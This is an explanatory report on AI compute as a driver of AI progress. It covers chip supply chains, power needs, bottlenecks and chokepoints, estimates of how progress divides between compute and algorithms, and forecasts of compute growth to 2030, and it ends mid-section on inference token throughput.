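# Compute as a bottleneck on AI progress, and the chokepoints in its supply chain

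## What is AI compute, and what does it take to supply it?

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large arrays of numbers called parameters. A computer multiplies and adds these numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for the parameters by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting the numbers after each batch. Both this process and the use of the finished system take far more arithmetic than ordinary computers can do. Developers therefore buy or rent specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and run them by the thousand in purpose-built data centres. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

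Compute interests economists and governments as well as engineers because supplying it takes heavy industry. The chips need special memory and packaging, and the finished machines need buildings and electricity. Each of these comes from a different industry that expands at its own pace. Some of these industries have many firms, while in others one or two firms supply the whole world. Understanding how the supply works is necessary to judge whether hardware sets the pace of AI progress and, separately, whether anyone could withhold it.

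### Operations, chips and watts

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a language model, the number of FLOP that go into training follows from a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × tokens × parameters

Tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. As each token passes forward through the network, the computer performs two operations for every parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, adds about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In August 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated about 4 × 10²⁵.

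The number of chips needed to perform a given FLOP total depends on the speed of the chips and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used advanced AI chip at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Meta ran 16,000 of them for 72 days. At full 16-bit speed they would have completed about 10²⁶ FLOP, but the run achieved roughly 40% of that. Chips spend the remaining time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

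This fraction, the utilisation, makes every such conversion uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. A run at 15% takes more than twice as many chip-hours as the same run at 35%.

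Chips also vary too much in speed for a plain count to measure compute, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's rated speed for 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53.

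The choice of precision can change a chip's H100-equivalent count a good deal. In 2024 Epoch AI counted a cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips as 66,000 H100-equivalents on a 16-bit comparison and 33,000 on an 8-bit one, because the 8-bit calculation doubled the H100's speed but not the Trainium2's. With the 2026 figures, the same cluster again counts as about 66,000. The unit also ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100 although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

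Electrical power is the third unit, and the one OpenAI has used to disclose the size of its fleet. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia's figures for a 1,016-GPU installation that the whole installation, including ordinary processors and networking equipment, draws 1.96 times as much power as the GPUs alone. Cooling and losses in power distribution add another fifth, bringing the total to about 1,650 watts per H100 (700 × 1.96 × 1.2), which Epoch rounds to 1,700. Meta's 16,000 chips therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW), as much as 23,000 American households use on average.

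The 1,700-watt figure applies to one chip under one set of assumptions. For the GB200, Epoch AI multiplied the chip's own power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for the building at peak load. Together these factors multiply the chip's power by 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 41% of what the site draws. Published figures may give IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or facility power, which adds cooling and losses and is 20% to 50% higher in Epoch AI's data on large AI sites. Average consumption at those sites is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because equipment is idle or under maintenance part of the time.

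A gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) is roughly the demand of a million American homes. How much compute it supports depends on the chips. Using 2026 allowances of 1,453 watts of IT power per H100 and 2,090 per GB200 GPU, one gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s or 480,000 GB200 GPUs, and those GB200 GPUs are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the 1.9 GW OpenAI had at the end of 2025 supported 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is wide partly because Epoch cannot be sure which kind of power OpenAI meant.

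### Training, inference and experiments

Training makes a model. Its last step, the final training run, produces the version the company releases. Analysts who quote a model's "training compute" usually mean the compute used in this run alone.

Inference is running a finished model for its users. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or some 810 billion FLOP per token for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token. By this simplified arithmetic, a popular model can use more compute for inference than for training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 45 trillion in this example.

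Experiments are everything that researchers run to find out what works, including small trial models, tests of a new method at increasing scale, and runs that fail. Using press reports and its own estimates, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on compute for inference in 2024 and $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending paid for the final training runs of released models. Roughly two thirds of the total therefore went to experiments and other work, such as generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and the research figure includes a guess about how the company spread its costs over several years.

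Denain and Wu checked the pattern against two smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending, because they keep chips less busy than a long final run does.

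The same chips can mostly do all three jobs, so a developer that wants to run more experiments can reassign machines that were serving users, but only if it controls those machines. When Amazon or Microsoft hosts another company's model for its own cloud customers, the model's developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

### From a drawing to a working machine

The firm that designs an AI chip usually does not manufacture it. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture of its own chip, the TPU, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders. The orders go to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's leading chips.

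TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and repeat this for each layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. Engineers call successive generations of this process nodes and give them labels such as "5 nanometre" and "3 nanometre".

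The finished wafer holds many copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculation. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts the wafer up, and keeps the dies that passed. At advanced nodes, 50% to 85% of dies typically pass, and the share falls as dies get larger. AI chips have large dies, so a wafer yields only dozens of them.

Memory chips are made in different factories from logic dies. A logic die can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the logic die. Even with the best memory of its day, the H100 gets only about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second while performing up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it has to perform about 670 operations for every byte to avoid sitting idle part of the time.

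Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging failures are expensive because they also ruin a good logic die and its memory.

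The packaged chip then goes into a server. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system, the NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one rack, with one ordinary processor for every two GPUs. Switches and cables link the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The data centre that houses them supplies cooling and steady power. The electricity comes from a plant beside the building or from the public grid. Using the grid requires transmission lines, transformers and the grid operator's approval to connect.

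### Weeks for a chip, years for a plant

To match chips with the materials that went into them, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies were ready roughly 16 weeks before a chip shipped, that packaging took place about 8 weeks before, and that the maker had bought the HBM by then. A chip that ships in mid-December therefore contains logic dies from August and was packaged in October. The methodology of the Epoch AI components dataset uses a shorter lag for logic, 10 weeks, counted from when the finished wafer leaves the factory. That is consistent with one to four weeks of testing and cutting, followed by about eight weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. After the sale, another half a quarter to two quarters may pass before the chip is running in a data centre, so the whole process from finished logic die to useful computation takes roughly seven months.

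These lags apply when the production lines already exist. New capacity takes far longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Power often takes longer. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that new transformers take up to two years to arrive, new American power plants wait an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transmission lines take about ten years to complete. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but five is more realistic for a very large station. The West County Energy Center in Florida, for example, received its permit in March 2006 and finished its third unit in July 2011. Chip factories also take years to build because they need clean rooms and specialised machinery.

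A buyer with money can move up the queue for chips within months, but the total number of chips available in any year depends mostly on decisions that manufacturers and utilities made several years earlier.

### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

Every AI chip needs its logic, memory and packaging in nearly fixed proportions, and it is useless without power. Output therefore follows the scarcest input:

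working chips = the smallest of (chips that the logic dies allow, chips that the HBM allows, chips that the packaging lines allow, chips that the available power can run)

The bottleneck is the input that supports the fewest working chips, and adding more of any other input doesn't raise that number. If a company has a 27 MW site and 20,000 H100s, it can run 16,000 of them at full power, and buying more would only add to the 4,000 in storage. Once the site has enough power for all its chips, the next scarcest input becomes the bottleneck. Designers can change how much of each input a later chip needs, for example by giving it less memory, but they can do little about chips already in production.

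A chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that one of them could cut others off. Writers often use the word interchangeably with "bottleneck", the stage that limits output, and Epoch AI calls packaging capacity a chokepoint in a passage about shortages. Logic wafers in 2024 were a chokepoint but not a bottleneck. TSMC made the wafers for Nvidia's leading chips, and Nvidia could not have replaced it in the short run. But the two million H100s that Epoch AI projected for that year needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity at the 5-nanometre node, so wafer supply did not limit output.

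Signs of a bottleneck include how fully existing production lines are running and how much buyers will pay for capacity. Identifying a chokepoint requires counting the suppliers and estimating how long a customer would need to replace one it lost, even if that supplier has spare capacity today. More production by the same firm in the same place relieves a bottleneck but doesn't remove a chokepoint. A second supplier elsewhere can remove a chokepoint even if it adds nothing to the world's total output.

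## How much of AI's progress comes from more compute?

A shortage of chips or electricity slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on having more of them. Developers can improve a model by using more compute to train it, or by finding better algorithms and data that get more out of the compute they have. Several research groups have tried to measure how much each has contributed, and some have asked whether algorithms would keep improving if compute grew more slowly.

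### Scaling laws

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that, over decades of research, simple methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten systems that relied on knowledge researchers had built in. Scaling laws quantify this pattern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines them as describing how a model's performance changes with its inputs for a given architecture and algorithm.

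For language models, the usual measure of performance is the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. A common form of the law is:

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. The exponent b sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute rises. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. At that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 19% of what remains. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their compute to improve at a steady rate.

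In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws and advised developers to increase model size faster than training text as their compute budgets grew. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla law, under which parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Later researchers traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the test models and partly to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted.

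The correction let developers train better models on the same hardware, so it counts as algorithmic progress. The benefit depended on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, and increasingly different results at larger scales.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twelve times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

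Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute successive models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the choice between an easy and a difficult level could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten. An easy level hides progress because older models can reach it just by using more compute.

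*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This is about 2.8-fold a year, which most writers round to three. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to data on hundreds of past systems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and can't support a long comparison. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale on which every model has a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

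capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gives an estimate of k, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

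This result is very sensitive to k. The estimated efficiency gain is about fourfold a year using the Llama 2 models and about twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 models. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the historical improvement was attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

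*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of these estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. This figure includes post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial pass through a large body of text. The review also reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill to the 2024 estimate, which shares an author with the review. That estimate assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Without that assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

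Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. ln 5 is 1.61 and ln 3 is 1.10, so compute's share is 1.61 out of 2.71, or 59%.

Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and progress, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, is 26% slower. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, efficiency grows only about 1.9-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold, and progress is 43% slower.

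| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Compute's share of progress | Slowdown if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Low end of Ho and colleagues | 100% | 43% |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate | 59% | 26% |
| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 47% | 20% |
| 10× | Best guess in the Epoch AI review | 41% | 18% |
| 50× | High end of Ho and colleagues | 29% | 13% |

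All rows assume that training compute grows 5-fold a year and then slows to 2.5-fold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, overall progress slows by 43% in every row. If algorithms have been improving 10-fold a year and keep that pace, overall progress slows by only 18%. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore matters more the faster algorithms have been improving.

### Gains that appear only at scale

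Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, treats algorithms as important mainly because they make it possible to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested a similar idea in experiments to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

They started with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the method of encoding word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM architecture, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which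 use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate is about 290 times that total.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss threshold and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Its loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, the fitted curves make the Transformer 352 times as efficient. At that scale, the switch to the Chinchilla law adds a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else adds 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla law, account for 88% of the total.

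The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

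*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the same distinction with separate small experiments. Techniques it classed as compute-dependent did not help a small model or made it slightly worse, while compute-independent ones helped at every scale. The most influential techniques tended to be compute-dependent.

If the finding holds for the largest models, compute and algorithms are harder to separate than the division into 59% and 41% suggests. Some of what the older estimates count as algorithmic progress is an old invention yielding larger gains as developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A developer who stopped adding compute would stop getting the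 gains that grow with scale.

Data may explain much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment in which Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of easy benchmarks 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the 2025 recipe and text improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold that would result if the two gains multiplied.

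The 1.57-fold figure is about half the usual threefold rate. Patel and Han think this is partly because their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also point out that many recipe changes save no compute and are meant to keep very large runs from failing, for instance by preventing parameter updates from growing out of control. Better data could matter less at the frontier, since a large model has enough parameters to learn from text that would take up too much of a small model's capacity.

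### The cost of finding better algorithms

Compute may also limit how fast researchers find new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP for all the models in the original publication's experiments. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, about a millionth of the compute Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

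Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Many of these produce exactly the same numbers faster, so researchers only had to check the speed, without training whole models. For the others, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made with limited compute. About half would have been possible with the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because researchers short of compute would learn to use it more efficiently. If the trend in compute use continues, though, the median innovation that needs a significant number of FLOP will need about 10²⁴ by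 2028.

This evidence understates the role of compute in some ways. It leaves out failed experiments, the work of confirming an idea at larger scale, and unpublished work from closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Counting innovations also gives each one the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few produced most of the gain. And an invention can take little compute to make but a lot to recognise. In a small experiment, the Transformer looks several times better than an LSTM, but at the scale of 2023 it is, by extrapolation, hundreds of times better. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

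Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. It estimated the cost of each model separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed a run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it started from estimated FLOP. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch estimates, about four fifths of the money went elsewhere.

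Still, the breakdown shows what OpenAI bought, which may be more than progress requires, and not all of the remaining money went to experiments. Denain and Wu looked for evidence that followers can skip experiments that the leader pays for. If they can, a company that copies what already works should put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

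### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks like evidence against the importance of compute. Each earlier GPT model used more training compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend.

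GPT-5 nevertheless scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale at its high reasoning setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap is as large as a typical year of frontier progress. With their average k of 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to close the gap by scaling alone.

Larger pre-training runs still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow estimated the relationship between compute and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of one another. Based on that relationship, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as expected from using ten times the pre-training compute.

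For GPT-5, OpenAI did more post-training on a smaller model, teaching it to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. The count for GPT-5's training also leaves out the experiments OpenAI was running. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can make a large advance without a larger final run, but it gives little evidence about whether the developer could have done so with less compute overall.

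Small models also quickly catch up with older large ones. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's 2020 model, GPT-3, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI's review of efficiency estimates, that comparison implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

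Many small models, however, are distilled, meaning that developers train them on the outputs of larger models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent model, BERT, at 3% of the original training cost. Distilled models can arrive quickly, but only after someone has trained the larger model, and a tally that includes only the small model's own training leaves out that compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes a related possibility in its list of limitations, that algorithms may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they create new ones.

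### What slower compute growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what the proportional case would mean for the years ahead. It measures progress with the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

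In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. New algorithms come only from experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. In the long run, therefore, the logarithm of A grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving 5-fold growth a year gives about 2.2-fold.

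They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The model predicts that, within each family, the horizon lengthens with the size of the training run along a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in horizon within the families, although the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models. The test does not check the assumption that experiments are the only source of better algorithms.

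For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI systems reach them later, after more years of slow growth. The slowdown had not begun by late 2026, when OpenAI's compute spending was still growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

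The assumption that capability and compute both grew at constant rates may be wrong. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew at a steady fivefold a year. If progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, the two are not strictly proportional. However, total research compute may have grown faster than training compute. Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

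Whitfill and colleagues also sketched a version of the model in which new algorithms come from researchers' labour as well as experiments. If labour kept growing while compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow by less. On the 3-fold estimate, a drop in compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year would then slow progress by 26% to 43%. The figure depends on how well researchers, whether people or AI systems, can make up for experiments they can't run.

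## How fast is compute growing, and is demand outrunning it?

The world's supply of AI compute is still growing very fast, but more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, in a surge led by the H100 after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but recorded no sales of them in the quarter that ended in July.

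### Which growth rate?

Several other growth rates are cited, and most are compatible with the 2.5-fold figure because they cover a different period or measure something else.

| Growth per year | What is growing | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 |
| 2.5× | The same | Since 2024 |
| 3.3× | The same | Since 2022 |
| 3× | All AI chips in existence | 2025 |
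| 2.3× | All Nvidia chips in existence | Since 2019 |
| 2.5× | Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 |

Epoch AI got the 3.3-fold figure (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) by fitting a trend to its January 2026 estimates of quarterly sales. The figure is higher than the October one because it averages the surge of 2023 with the slower years that followed. Data for chip makers other than Nvidia and Google starts only in 2024, but they made less than 10% of the total at that point, so the gap probably matters little. Epoch's work on how many tokens the world's chips can produce gives a similar figure, 3.4-fold, for the growth of total computing capacity.

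After a surge in sales, total compute capacity can grow faster than sales for a while before its growth rate falls towards that of sales. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7 times that of the year before. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the stock in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 GW. If the stock tripled in a year, about 10 million of those were new. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers will add 25 million and end the year with 40 million, 2.7 times as many as they started with.

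The largest data centres have grown faster than total compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

### A forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For each of four things that might limit this growth, it conservatively estimated how much would be available in 2030 and calculated the largest run that amount would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the power or chips available for AI.

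| Possible limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time a signal takes to get through the network and back. Each training step must go through the model's layers one after another, and more chips can't shorten that sequence much. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens teach the model less and less. Larger models therefore need more steps, and each step has a minimum duration.

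Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B took, and about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

The power arithmetic starts from the 27 MW that Llama 3.1 405B needed. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and expected developers to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the work done per watt. It also expected runs to last three times as long, so that the same energy would be spread over more days:

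27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch rounds this to 6 GW. It estimated the capacity of all American data centres at about 40 GW in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives roughly 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary uses such as web services, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one run, it would have about 8 GW, spread over sites in several regions. That is slightly more than the 6 GW run needs, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

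The forecast is less certain than the central estimates suggest, because the 2 × 10²⁹ run lies above the bottom of the range for power, chips and data. A pessimistic outcome on any one of them would rule it out. For example, under the Chinchilla law, a run with 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 70 times the text, or roughly a quadrillion tokens. That is well above the 400 trillion at the low end of the data range.

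More than two years later, the physical side of the forecast is holding up well. Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW, which reaches the bottom of the forecast's range for a single campus years before 2030. Chips also look sufficient. By Epoch's ratio of chips to FLOP, a 2 × 10²⁹ run needs about 22 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 650 million by the end of 2029, and the run would occupy 3% of them. Even if sales grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2027 on, the total would be near 220 million, and the run would need 10%. A company could plausibly have that many chips, although it would have to serve its users with the ones it had left.

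It is less clear that anyone is building towards a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used 1/400 as much compute. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach that size in late 2029, or in early 2029 if it grew fivefold. But developers disclose little about recent models, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's forecast covered technical feasibility and left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a run. Some have since preferred to use the chips for experiments and for serving users.

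### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

Serving users takes a growing part of the supply, so the amount of text that existing chips can produce is a useful measure of whether compute is short. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this amount for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The estimate assumes that the model runs on every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

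A chip processes a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and caches intermediate results for every token. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters and the cache from memory for each token. Prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip calculates, and decoding by how fast the memory supplies data.

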